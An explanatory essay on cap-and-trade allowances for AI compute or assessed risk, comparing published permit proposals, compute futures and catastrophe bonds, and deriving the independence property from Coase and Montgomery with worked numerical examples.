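# Tradable allowances for compute or risk among AI developers: efficiency and allocation

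## What is a tradable allowance, and what would it limit among AI developers?

A tradable allowance, or permit, is a right to do a fixed amount of something that a regulator limits. The holder may use the right or sell it. Governments have used such allowances mainly to limit air pollution. The United States opened a market in sulphur dioxide allowances for power stations in 1995, and the European Union opened one for carbon dioxide in 2005. A similar system could apply to AI developers, the companies that train and run AI systems. Each allowance would permit its holder to use one unit of compute, or to create one unit of assessed risk, in a stated period. Compute is the computation used to train or run an AI system. Regulators can measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), in chips, or in the electric power the chips draw.

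The economic case for a limit starts from external costs, which an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a larger training run would earn a developer $200 million after all its own expenses, but the finished model would add a 1-in-1,000 chance of a cyberattack on a power grid that costs other people $400 billion. The expected harm to those people is $400 million, twice the developer's gain, but a developer that considers only its own accounts would still go ahead. Wider deployment creates the same problem, because each new customer brings in revenue while other people bear part of the risk of misuse. Lawsuits can shift some of the cost back to the developer, but only up to the value of what it owns.

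Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat this unpriced risk as a market failure, and their formula for the value of an AI investment makes the gap easy to locate. Risk-adjusted value is

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X),

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. A cautious investor has a high λ and avoids volatile projects. But E(X) covers private returns only, unless someone deliberately adds the external costs, so the $400 million in the example appears nowhere in the sum. Tomei and colleagues look to insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence to bring such risks into private decisions. Under a cap the regulator fixes the total amount of the risky activity, and a price comes out of the trading.

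### How cap-and-trade works

The regulator first sets the cap, the total number of allowances it will issue for a period, say a year. It then gives the allowances away or auctions them. The initial allocation is how many allowances each holder has before any trading.

A developer's decision to trade depends on its marginal value, which is what one more unit of compute is worth to it minus the cost of the compute itself. If that value is below the market price of an allowance, the developer does better by selling an allowance than by using it. If it is above the price, the developer does better by buying. These trades change who uses the compute but not the total set by the regulator.

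At the end of the period, each developer reports its use, and the regulator or an outside verifier checks the report. The developer surrenders one allowance for every unit used, and the regulator cancels them. A developer that holds 40 allowances and has used 46 units must get six more before the deadline or pay a penalty. The penalty has to exceed the market price of the allowances, because otherwise paying it would be cheaper than buying them and the cap would no longer limit total use. In the European carbon market, a company that falls short pays €100 per tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the missing allowances the next year.

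Most schemes also allow banking, in which a holder keeps unused allowances for a later period. Banking steadies the price and rewards early cuts. It suits carbon dioxide because the damage depends mostly on how much gas accumulates over decades, so a tonne emitted in 2027 does about the same harm as one emitted in 2030. It suits compute less well because a developer could save allowances for three years and use them all on one very large training run, which may well be more dangerous than three ordinary ones. Better algorithms would also let the developer get more capability out of each saved FLOP by then. A regulator worried about the largest runs would probably want to make allowances expire or limit how many a developer may carry forward.

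### What a regulator could cap

The unit of the allowance settles who must hold it and what somebody has to measure.

| What the cap limits | Who would hold the allowances | What an inspector would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer that trains the model | FLOP in each training run |
| Compute or power for inference (running a trained model for its users) | The data centre's operator, or the developer that rents it | Chip-hours or megawatt-hours |
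| Chip production | The chipmaker or importer | Chips sold, weighted by performance |
| Number of training runs | The developer | Runs above a stated size |
| Assessed risk | The developer | A score from an independent assessment |

Training compute is simple to calculate if the inspector can trust the records. Ten thousand chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second and working at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But all these figures come from the developer's or cloud provider's own logs, and the developer has a reason to understate them. Electricity is easier to meter from outside, but the inspector cannot tell from a meter reading whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, so a cap on power would in practice limit both. The cap would also encourage developers to use more efficient chips, which do more computation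 on the same power, so computation could keep growing under it.

A cap on chips would move the obligation upstream to a handful of manufacturers, where chips are easiest to count. Regulators already have a suitable unit. A US export rule of November 2026 uses "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. According to *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (Investing News Network, 2026), the rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million such units to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is roughly the capacity of 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 16,000 units per chip. The rule sets a licensing threshold and creates no tradable allowance, but an allowance could use the same unit. A cap on new chips would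 not cover those that data centres already own.

The number of training runs is probably the easiest unit to game, though it looks like the simplest. A run above the threshold would require the same number of allowances whether it just clears the threshold or exceeds it a hundredfold, so developers would have a reason to make each permitted run as large as they can. They could also stretch the definition of one run, for instance by resuming training on last year's model.

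Assessed risk is the unit closest to what the regulator cares about, but it is also the hardest to measure. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a proposal for insuring against AI disasters, illustrates what such a unit would need. It calls for a Catastrophic Risk Index, a standardised, independent score of each developer's safety practices and operational controls, and names METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI safety institute among the bodies whose evaluations could feed into one. Such an index can work for insurance if it only separates safer developers from riskier ones. A cap requires more because the regulator has to add the scores up, so 30 units at one developer and 70 at another must together represent 100 units of expected harm. AI Frontiers notes that insurers lack the stable record of past damages they would normally use to produce such figures. A compromise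 is to keep compute as the unit and apply a risk weight, which sets how many allowances a developer surrenders per unit of compute based on its assessed risk.

### Taxes, credits, compute futures and catastrophe bonds

A cap limits the total compute developers can use and lets the market set the price, while a tax fixes the price per unit but not the total. A regulator could set a tax that led to the same total use as any given cap if it knew exactly what compute was worth to every developer, but no regulator knows this, and the value changes quickly. In May 2026, Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that the hourly rent of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chip had doubled since February, and cited data that put the rise in the older H100's rent at 63% in a month. Memory shortages explain part of such rises. To the extent that demand explains the rest, a tax set in February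 would have allowed more compute by May than the regulator intended. Under a cap, the same increase in demand would have raised the price of allowances but not the total compute used. A cap is safer if danger rises steeply past some amount of compute. If danger rises evenly, a tax spares developers a price spike at little extra risk.

Credit programmes also create something to trade, and some have no cap. A developer earns credits by using less than its baseline, an estimate of what it would otherwise have used, and sells them to developers that want to exceed theirs. If the regulator sets a baseline of 100 units for a developer that had planned to use only 80, the developer earns 20 credits without changing anything, and the buyer uses 20 more units. Total use also grows as new developers enter with their own baselines. A programme could instead award credits for safety work, but the regulator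 would still have to guess what the developer would have done without the reward.

People already buy and sell compute by the hour, and this trade is easy to mistake for a permit market. In late November 2026, The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported that Asian data centres were hurrying to resell capacity to American buyers after US rules had cut into their Chinese business. An index from the start-up Liquid Compute showed the hourly rent of Nvidia's B300 chip falling from $7.72 to $7.19 in under a month. Buyers in that market purchase machine time, but under a cap on compute they would also have to buy allowances to use it, at a separate price.

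Compute futures resemble tradable allowances even less. A futures contract locks in a price today for a later date, and the contracts announced in 2026 track the rent of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. CME Group (2026), the largest American derivatives exchange operator, announced its version in May. Under the terms in CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month's use of one chip, and is settled in money, so no chips change hands. If a developer buys one contract at $4 an hour (an invented price) and the rental index ends at $5, the developer receives $730 to set against its higher rent. There is no limit on the number of contracts, because any two parties with opposite views of the price can create another.

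In November, 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, had extended its review of the American contracts by at least 60 days. According to the report, which relied on unnamed sources, trading could therefore start in early 2027 at the soonest. In Europe, Compute Desk (2026), which compiles GPU price indexes, announced on 3 December that futures settled against its indexes were open for trading on a venue under Cypriot supervision.

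The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a market in which most prices are set in private deals, an hour of compute from one provider is not interchangeable with an hour from another, and dominant firms may be able to move prices. Allowances would avoid the second problem because the regulator defines the unit and every allowance is identical, though someone must still convert different chips into that unit. They would not avoid the problem of dominant firms. The purpose of a cap is also to hold down total compute, whereas the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a financial market in compute to help start-ups and universities get more of it, as MeriTalk reported in July 2025.

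The last instrument that could be confused with a tradable allowance is the catastrophe bond, because it seems to put risk itself up for sale. In the scheme that AI Frontiers proposes, a developer sets up a separate legal entity, and investors put money into it as collateral in return for a yearly coupon from the developer. If a disaster that meets the contract's definition occurs, some or all of the collateral goes toward the damage and the investors lose it. AI Frontiers assumes an expected yearly loss of 2% of the collateral and adds four to six times that figure to compensate investors for the uncertainty, which makes a coupon of 10% to 14%. Five large developers paying about $10 million a year each could then support $350 million to $500 million of coverage, which is small compared with the damage from a disaster on the scale of the power-grid example.

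A catastrophe bond transfers the financial loss from a disaster, not permission to create the risk. The proposal aims at safety as well as compensation. Riskier developers would pay a surcharge on the coupon, set by the Catastrophic Risk Index, and regulators could make cover a condition of a licence. The surcharge would then work much like a tax on risk. Any developer willing to pay it could add as much risk as it liked, so there would be no limit on the total risk across developers.

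Only the cap sets that limit. Once a regulator has chosen a cap, it still has to ask whether developers meet it at least cost and who ends up richer. A market is cost-effective if it meets the cap with the smallest total loss of value, even if the cap itself is too tight or too loose. A developer that receives 1,000 free allowances when each sells for $50,000 (invented figures again) is $50 million richer, whether it sells them or uses them. Economists often separate the two questions by appealing to the independence property, the claim that the final use of allowances after trade does not depend on who held them at the start.

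## What permit schemes have been proposed for AI?

Researchers and policy writers have proposed permit schemes for AI that limit different things. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes capping the electric power that companies use for inference, to save energy and help small firms compete. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes capping the compute used for high-stakes training runs. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a fictional scenario that is also a policy plan, governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, partly by capping the production of robots and compute. The same group's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes a rule without trading, under which each AI company would devote fixed shares of its compute to customers and to safety research.

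| | Bornstein and Bedi | Christoph | *AI 2040* | *How to pace the US frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Save energy, help small firms | Make developers pay for risky training | Slow the growth of AI-run industry | Slow the most advanced AI research |
| Unit | Megawatts for inference | Compute, adjusted by a risk weight | Robots, and chips in H100-equivalents | Percentage of a company's compute |
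| Coverage | Companies above a set number of FLOP | Developers of high-stakes training runs | Robot and chip production in member countries | Frontier AI companies in the US |
| Cap | Rises and falls with companies' computing | A total for each period | National totals that grow up to fourfold a year | No total |
| Trading | Yes, with banking | Yes, with auctions | Auctions, under the name of cap-and-trade | No |
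| Enforcement | Harsh penalties and taxes | Random audits, escalating penalties | Monitored industrial zones | Auditors inside the companies |

### A cap on power for inference

Bornstein and Bedi worry that the race to build larger models leaves few universities or start-ups able to afford the chips and makes data centres use more and more electricity. They estimate that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer 2.5 billion prompts, which is a steady 35 megawatts. Under their scheme, a governing body would give each covered company free allowances for power. If each allowance covered one megawatt, OpenAI would need about 35 of them for those prompts. Companies could sell spare allowances or bank them for later years, and would face harsh penalties if they used more power than their allowances covered.

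The cap would apply to inference but not to training. Bornstein and Bedi fear that a limit on all computation would hold back research, and they point out that inference earns much of the industry's revenue and causes an outsized share of its emissions. The exemption is a large gap for a regulator concerned with dangerous models, since a developer could train a model of any size without allowances. The regulator would also have to police the boundary between inference and training, because developers often run existing models to produce training data for new ones. The same computation would need allowances if its output went to customers but not if it went into a training set.

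Their model of a company's choice is short enough to follow in full. A company picks x, the number of FLOP it uses in a year. More computing lowers the AI model's error, which they write as x^(−k), where k is a positive number that sets how fast the error falls. Each FLOP costs a in electricity, cooling and equipment. Without a cap the company maximises

u(x) = −x^(−k) − ax.

It adds compute until the reduction in error from one more FLOP equals the cost of that FLOP. At that point kx^(−k−1) = a, so x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

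A permit market adds a price b per FLOP. The company holds allowances that cover F FLOP and sells y of them, where a negative y means that it buys:

u(x, y) = −x^(−k) − ax + by, with x + y ≤ F.

Unused allowances earn nothing in a one-year model, so the company sells every one it does not need, and y = F − x. Putting that into the formula turns the last two terms into −(a + b)x + bF. The company's choice of x has no effect on bF, so that term drops out of the decision and the answer becomes

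x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

F does not appear in it. A company with many free allowances gives up the b it could have sold one for each time it uses one, and a company with none pays b to buy one, so both face the same cost for the next FLOP. This is the independence property for a single company at a given price.

Bornstein and Bedi conclude that companies under the scheme "provably" use fewer FLOP. The algebra is correct, because a + b is larger than a whenever b is positive. But they choose b themselves, setting it in their plots to either a fixed 0.01 or the square root of a. In a real market, the price depends on the supply of allowances and the demand for them, and companies can only buy what others sell.

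In general, allowances reduce total computing use only if the regulator issues fewer than companies would have used without a cap. Suppose there are two identical companies, with k = 1 and a = 0.01 in arbitrary units. Without a cap, each uses 10 units of computing, 20 in all. If the regulator issues allowances for 14.14 units, 5 to the first company and 9.14 to the second, then at a price of 0.01 each company wants to use 7.07 units. The first buys 2.07 from the second, and the market clears. If the regulator instead gives each company 10, both would still like to use 7.07 and sell 2.93 at that price, but there is no buyer. The price falls to zero and both go back to using 10. The European carbon market had this problem in its early years, when, as Christoph recounts, there were too many permits and the price crashed.

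The same accounting weakens Bornstein and Bedi's claim that a company with a large enough allocation can end up better off than with no scheme. In the example, a company with 10 units of allowances and a price of 0.01 scores −0.183, against −0.2 with no scheme, but only if someone buys its surplus. In the case where the market clears, the second company rises to −0.191 and the first falls to −0.233, which lowers their total from −0.4 to −0.424. Payments between companies cancel out, and each company was already using the amount that suited it best, so in this model a cap that reduces use always leaves the covered companies worse off as a group. The benefit has to come from outside the group, for instance from lower emissions.

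The scheme would probably issue too many allowances. The regulator would allocate them in proportion to each company's computing, at a standard amount of power per FLOP, so the total would grow with the industry. A company that exactly met the standard would receive enough for all its computing, and the cap would bind only if the standard were stricter than the industry's average. Bornstein and Bedi expect the standard to tighten each year as companies become more efficient, and total FLOP to fall as a result. But total FLOP would not necessarily fall. If chips come to need 20% less power per FLOP and the regulator tightens the standard by 20%, companies can do as much computing as before on 20% less power.

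Small firms might also gain less than Bornstein and Bedi hope. The scheme covers only companies above a set amount of computing, so a university or start-up below that threshold would receive no allowances to sell. A firm above it would have to beat the standard to have any to spare, and large companies can be very good at that. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. Their chief example of efficiency, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, saved money largely by needing fewer FLOP for each answer. Such a company could sell its spare allowances at first, but its allocation would shrink if the regulator based later allocations on recent FLOP, perhaps with a two-year average like the European carbon market's.

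The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the work for 2026 under a new title, *Position: We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*. The paper argues for both using market-based methods and researching them further. Its model seems best read as part of that argument, because it explains how one company responds to a permit price, and a regulator would still need to work out what price a given cap would produce.

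### Permits for high-stakes training runs

Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes a scheme for the development of dangerous models, which Bornstein and Bedi leave out. A regulator would decide which training runs count as high-stakes, based on their compute and on signs of what the models can do. It would then cap the total compute for those runs in each period and auction permits, which developers could trade. Each developer would have a risk weight that scales the number of permits it needs, based on independent evaluations of its safeguards and of how easily people could misuse its models. If permits cost $1 million each (an invented price) and a run needed 100 at the standard weight, safeguards that lowered the weight by a fifth would save the developer $20 million. Christoph wants to give developers a financial reason to do safety work, which so far depends mostly on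 voluntary promises.

He prefers limits on compute to direct limits on capability because cloud providers already record compute use by the GPU-hour. However, GPU-hours do not show what the chips were doing, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to keep the records.

Christoph admits that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, for instance by resuming training from a saved copy, so that two runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each fall below a threshold of 10^26. A regulator could prevent this by counting all the computation used to produce a model, but it would then need records that go back years and perhaps come from several companies.

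Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties for enforcement. The penalties have to make up for the cheating that auditors miss. If auditors catch one evader in ten, the fine must exceed ten times what the evader saved. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Auditors could therefore probably check every declared run, and random inspections would be more useful for finding undeclared ones.

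Christoph also concedes that compute is not the same as harm, so he would combine permits with evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses of AI. He acknowledges that regulators took years to calibrate carbon markets, that defining a high-stakes run would be difficult, and that a government could use the monitoring system to surveil private research.

Christoph replies that financial regulators already handle similar problems. They require banks to hold capital in proportion to the riskiness of their assets, even though the risk weights are imprecise and banks try to game them. The comparison is fair but less reassuring than he suggests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the rules gave top-rated mortgage securities a low weight, so banks could hold large amounts of them against little capital, and many turned out to be far riskier than the weight implied. A mistaken weight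 for AI could likewise make compute cheap for a developer whose dangers evaluators had missed. Christoph also proposes no figures for the cap or the weights, so it is too early to estimate what his scheme would cost or how much it would slow developers down.

### National caps on robots and compute in *AI 2040*

The permits in *AI 2040* (by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others) are part of a much larger plan, in which the US and Chinese governments act together to slow AI down. AI Futures Project calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the countries that join the agreement confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where they monitor factories much as they monitor data centres. They also limit growth in their robot and compute production to a factor of four a year.

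A limit that allows quadrupling every year is loose by ordinary standards, since it permits 256-fold growth in four years. It restricts production in the story only because output would otherwise grow even faster, as AI-run factories could build robots that could build more factories. By 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, a count that converts other chips into Nvidia H100s by performance. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

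These figures are fictional and imply an economy very unlike today's. At $200,000 each, 80 million permits would cost $16 trillion, about half of what the US economy produced in 2025. The permit price is roughly the marginal value of a robot, so a high price means that the cap is holding production well below what companies would choose.

Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a plan in which governments auction the permits and use the money for a citizen dividend. An auction gives permits to the highest bidders on the day, but resale would also matter because the best use of a permit could change within months in an economy growing this fast.

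Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum and call it "compute cap-and-trade". They put the limit at one doubling a year, but a factor of four is two doublings. They may mean the growth of the whole economy, which they put at about 85% a year by 2032–33, rather than the production of chips and robots.

Plan A's cap would initially exclude consumer chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains why: a secret project to train a dangerous model on ordinary computers might need 5–10% of all such computers in the world, and not even the Chinese government could enlist that many unnoticed. If production of consumer chips were on course to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would consider bringing them under cap-and-trade, redesigning them to prevent their use in AI training, or both. Requiring permits only for the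 old designs would give manufacturers a reason to adopt the new ones.

Under national caps, countries must also agree on how to divide the total among themselves before any company bids. If they allocated robots by population, China would receive about four times as many as the United States. If they allocated them by the number each country already had, the country that had built the most by the time of the agreement would get the larger share, so both would have a reason to build quickly during negotiations. Cross-border trade in permits could reduce the loss from a poor division. Without it, the same permit might sell for $200,000 in one country and far less in another, and the world would get less value from the same number of robots.

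### Fixed shares of compute, without trading

In August 2026, a month after *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project described four options that the United States could adopt by itself. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. A milder option sets minimum shares, for example 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A third option would forbid companies to use any model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended. The last option, a limit on each company's assessed risk, would need much more preparation.

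The minimum shares would push companies towards serving customers, the activity that Bornstein and Bedi want to cap. Serving customers uses a great deal of electricity, but it also earns money without directly improving the next model. AI Futures Project would ban two practices that could turn this work into training data. A company could not have an outside firm generate data with its model and send the data back for training, and it could not train on records of its customers' conversations. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check how it used its compute.

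The safety share relies on publication because auditors would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, and much work mixes the two. If a company has to publish the code and results, it bears the full expense of any capability research it does with that compute, while all its competitors benefit. But a company might avoid running safety experiments on its best models if the published code would reveal how they worked. AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting at around 5%, with some approved exceptions, and raising the share once the research proves useful. Its projections assume that there is still some benefit to capabilities, equal to another 5% of the company's compute.

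Companies could not sell their unused shares to each other, and the rule would not limit total compute. A company that wanted one more unit for capability research would have to add 20 units: 14 for customers, 5 for safety and 1 for the research. It could keep growing as long as it could find the customers and the chips.

A government could make such shares tradable. Many US states already do this for renewable electricity. Each utility must supply a minimum share of it, and one that falls short can buy certificates from others that have a surplus. Suppose two AI companies have 1,000 units of compute each, so each may use 50 for capability research. If one wants to use only 10, it could sell its right to the other 40, and the buyer could use 90. Total capability research would stay within 100 units, and both companies would gain from the sale. But the rule is meant to slow the most advanced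 models, and the buyer, quite possibly the leading developer, would have nearly twice as much compute to advance them. A ban on trading would prevent that concentration, but the companies would lose the gains from trade.

AI Futures Project also likes uniform shares because a government could not easily use them to punish a company it disliked, whereas it could use individual risk assessments that way. The same worry applies to Christoph's risk weights, which depend on evaluators' judgement, but much less to a market in which every developer surrenders the same number of permits per unit of compute. The group concedes that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Extra time would be worth more later, when models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. A regulator could adjust for this by lowering the share left for capability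 research as models improve, or by tightening the cap in a permit market.

### Compute thresholds in current law

None of these designs comes from a government. The best-known compute rules in the United States and the European Union have used thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes how developers whose training runs exceed a certain size must report them, test the model's capabilities and monitor incidents. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 10^26 FLOP has become the standard threshold for extra scrutiny. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used that figure, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

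Bornstein and Bedi cite the American and European rules as a precedent for regulating AI through FLOP. The rules set a precedent for counting FLOP, which a permit market would also require, but their thresholds do not ration compute. Ten developers may all train models above 10^26 FLOP in the same year if each meets its duties, and a developer that stays below the threshold has no unused right to sell. The licensing system proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation* is somewhat closer to a permit market, because only developers that submitted to oversight could train potentially risky models. But the licences would set conditions on each developer without limiting what they all did in total.

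AI Futures Project believes that the US government could order companies to slow down today with little preparation, though some measures might need approval from Congress. Tradable permits would also raise the legal question of what the holder owns. Congress settled this for sulphur dioxide in 1990 by stating in the law that an allowance is not a property right and that the government may limit or cancel it. A compute market would probably need a similar clause. Without one, developers that had paid for permits at auction could claim compensation if the regulator cut the cap after new evidence of danger.

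## Why would a competitive market reach the same result from any starting allocation?

In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company's free allowances didn't affect how much computing it did at a given price. The independence property also requires that the price not change with the initial allocation. If it did, moving allowances from one developer to another would change how much computing all of them did. Economists have proved that the price stays the same under certain conditions, developing an idea that goes back to an article about straying cattle.

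### Coase's bargain, which has no cap

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a cattle-raiser whose steers wander onto a neighbour's farm and eat the crops. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs an extra $3. If it does not, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the steer removed, and a cattle-raiser who keeps it gives up that money. Under either rule, the third steer is worth keeping only if it earns at least $3 more than its other costs, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

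This works only if making a deal costs nothing, which Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When that costs more than they would gain from the deal, they don't make it, and the outcome depends on whom the law favoured at the start.

Later economists turned the argument into the "Coase theorem". Medema (2020) separates two claims in it. The first is that if people are rational and deals cost nothing, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at first. The second, stronger claim is that under some further conditions they will reach the same efficient outcome regardless of who starts with the rights. The independence property is this second claim applied to allowances.

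In Coase's bargain, the person who suffers the harm negotiates with the person who causes it over how much harm there will be, with no regulator or cap. In the earlier power-grid example, the people facing $400 million of expected harm could pay the developer $300 million to give up its $200 million gain, and both sides would be better off. But there might be millions of these people, and each would do better to let the others pay.

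*Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) cites a 2016 proof by Ellingsen and Paltseva that the theorem holds only for one polluter and one victim, unless the people on each side can coordinate. Deryugina, Moore and Tol found real bargains among larger groups, but could not tell whether these reached the best possible outcome or only improved on what came before. *Instruments for Environmental Policy*, a chapter published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, calls Coase's solution "of limited relevance" to the major environmental problems.

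### Could rival developers agree on a limit themselves?

An agreement among frontier developers could fail even though there are far fewer of them than potential victims. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why, using a model of firms that replace workers with AI, a different problem with similar incentives. Each firm saves money by automating a job. The worker who loses it then spends less on what all the firms sell, and the firm that made the cut bears only its own share of the lost sales.

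Let N be the number of firms, s the saving from automating a job, ℓ the sales the whole industry loses as a result, and k a number that sets how quickly further jobs become harder to automate. A firm acting alone automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs. If all the firms maximised their joint profit, each would automate only (s − ℓ)/k. If M of them form a group, each member automates (s − Mℓ/N)/k.

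With the values that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use in one illustration (seven firms, s = 0.7, ℓ = 0.35 and k = 1, with the wage set at 1), each firm acting alone automates 65% of its jobs. All seven would earn more if they all stopped at 35%. If six agree to hold back and one refuses, the six settle at 40% and the seventh stays at 65%. Under their profit formula, each firm gains 6.1% of its original wage bill, compared with no automation, if all seven cooperate, and 1.6% if none do. A firm that stays out while the other six cooperate gains 9.1%, so every firm would like an agreement but would prefer to be the one outside it.

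Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give several reasons why a full agreement would not form or last. A member gains by breaking it. The harm each firm causes is spread thinly across the others, so no pair of firms has much reason to negotiate. Rivals cannot observe how much a firm has automated. Automation is also hard to reverse, so punishing a firm later does not undo the automation.

Some of this applies less to AI developers, because they are few and compute is easier to measure than automation. But rivals still cannot look inside each other's data centres, and nobody can untrain a model once its weights exist. The developers' case is also worse in one respect, because most of the damage from a dangerous model could fall on people outside the industry. The 35% is the best level for the firms' own profits, so even a unanimous agreement among developers would probably set too loose a limit.

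*The AI Layoff Trap* proposes a tax on each automated job, collected by an authority that can demand records rivals cannot see. The paper compares six policies, but a cap with trading is not one of them. In a model with identical firms and known costs, though, such a cap would produce the same 35% if the authority issued that number of permits.

### Dales adds the cap, and Montgomery the proof

The Canadian economist John Dales proposed a market in pollution rights in 1968, while working on the pollution of the Great Lakes. According to *Efficiency without Optimality* (Berta, 2020), he thought that nobody could measure the damage from pollution well enough to calculate the best amount. He therefore wanted governments to choose the amount as a political decision, sell that number of rights and let the holders trade them. He thought economists had a great deal to say about how to reach the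 chosen total, but nothing special to say about what it should be.

Berta finds a looser connection between Dales's market and Coase's work than historians often suggest when they describe the market as an application of Coase. Dales took from Coase the idea that a government can define and sell a right to *use* water without selling the water. He did not discuss bargaining between polluters and victims. In his market, the victims' interests count only when the government sets the total, after which the polluters trade with each other.

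Dales did not formally prove that this would be cheap, but Montgomery (1972) did in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*. He started from Kenneth Arrow's earlier idea of a separate market for each pair of polluter and victim. Each of these markets has only one buyer and one seller, so no competition pushes the price to the right level. As Berta explains, Montgomery noticed that victims usually do not care whose pollution reaches them. All the polluters can then trade the same permit in one market, and he proved that if this market is competitive, it meets the government's standard at the least total cost to the firms.

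A year later, Bergstrom (1973), in *The Use of Markets to Control Pollution*, pointed out that trade in a fixed number of divisible pollution tickets has the same form as trade in ordinary private goods. Pollution itself is hard to trade because everyone nearby shares it, but a ticket has one owner at a time, like a loaf of bread. As a corollary, the least-cost result holds whether the government auctions the permits or gives them away, which Tietenberg (2003) calls "rather remarkable".

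### How the initial allocation drops out

Suppose developer i starts with e_i allowances and uses x_i units of compute. Let v_i(x_i) be the total value it gets from those units, after paying for the compute itself. If allowances trade at price p, the developer buys x_i − e_i of them, or sells if that number is negative. It chooses x_i to maximise

v_i(x_i) − p(x_i − e_i).

Multiplied out, this is v_i(x_i) − p·x_i + p·e_i. As in Bornstein and Bedi's model, the initial allocation adds only a fixed sum of money, p·e_i, and drops out of the choice of x_i. One more unit of compute adds the marginal value v_i′(x_i) and costs p, whoever held the allowance at the start, just as Coase's third steer cost $3 under either law. The developer therefore stops where

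v_i′(x_i) = p.

The price comes from the cap, Q. Total use has to equal the number of allowances, so

x_1(p) + x_2(p) + … + x_n(p) = Q.

If each additional unit of compute is worth less to a developer than the one before, every developer uses less as the price rises, so only one price satisfies this equation. The equation depends on the total allocation, Q, but not on how the regulator divides it among developers.

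The outcome is also cost-effective. If one more unit were worth $40 million to one developer and the last unit were worth $20 million to another, moving a unit from the second to the first would create $20 million of value. In a competitive market, developers trade until the marginal value of a unit is the same for all of them, so no such gain remains.

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the marginal value of compute to a developer using x units is 100 − x for developer A, 80 − x for B and 60 − x for C, in millions of dollars per unit. Without a cap, each adds compute until another unit is worth nothing, so they use 100, 80 and 60 units. A regulator then issues 150 allowances, each covering one unit. At a price of $20 million per allowance, the three developers would want 180 units in total, and at $40 million they would want only 120. At $30 million they want 70, 50 and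 30 units, which add up to 150.

The total value of a developer's compute is the sum of the marginal values of all its units. For A that is 100 × 70 − 70²/2, or $4,550 million. The total is $2,750 million for B and $1,350 million for C.

| Rule | Units used by A, B and C | Total units | Total value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100, 80, 60 | 240 | 10,000 |
| Fixed limit of 50 each, no trade | 50, 50, 50 | 150 | 8,250 |
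| 150 allowances with trade | 70, 50, 30 | 150 | 8,650 |

With trade, the cap removes 37.5% of the compute but only 13.5% of the value, because the developers give up their least valuable units. Fixed limits cost $400 million more because they stop A when another unit would be worth $50 million, while C still uses units worth as little as $10 million.

Who gets the $8,650 million depends on who started with the allowances. The table below compares an equal split with one that strongly favours A.

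| Initial allocation (A, B, C) | Trades at $30 million each | Final use | A's net value | B's net value | C's net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | A buys 20 from C | 70, 50, 30 | 3,950 | 2,750 | 1,950 |
| 110, 40, 0 | A sells 10 to B and 30 to C | 70, 50, 30 | 5,750 | 2,450 | 450 |

Under the allocation that favours A, C loses $1,500 million, the market value of the 50 allowances it no longer receives. It still uses 30 units, because each is worth at least $30 million to it. If the regulator auctioned all 150 allowances at $30 million each, the developers would again use 70, 50 and 30 units, and the government would collect $4,500 million.

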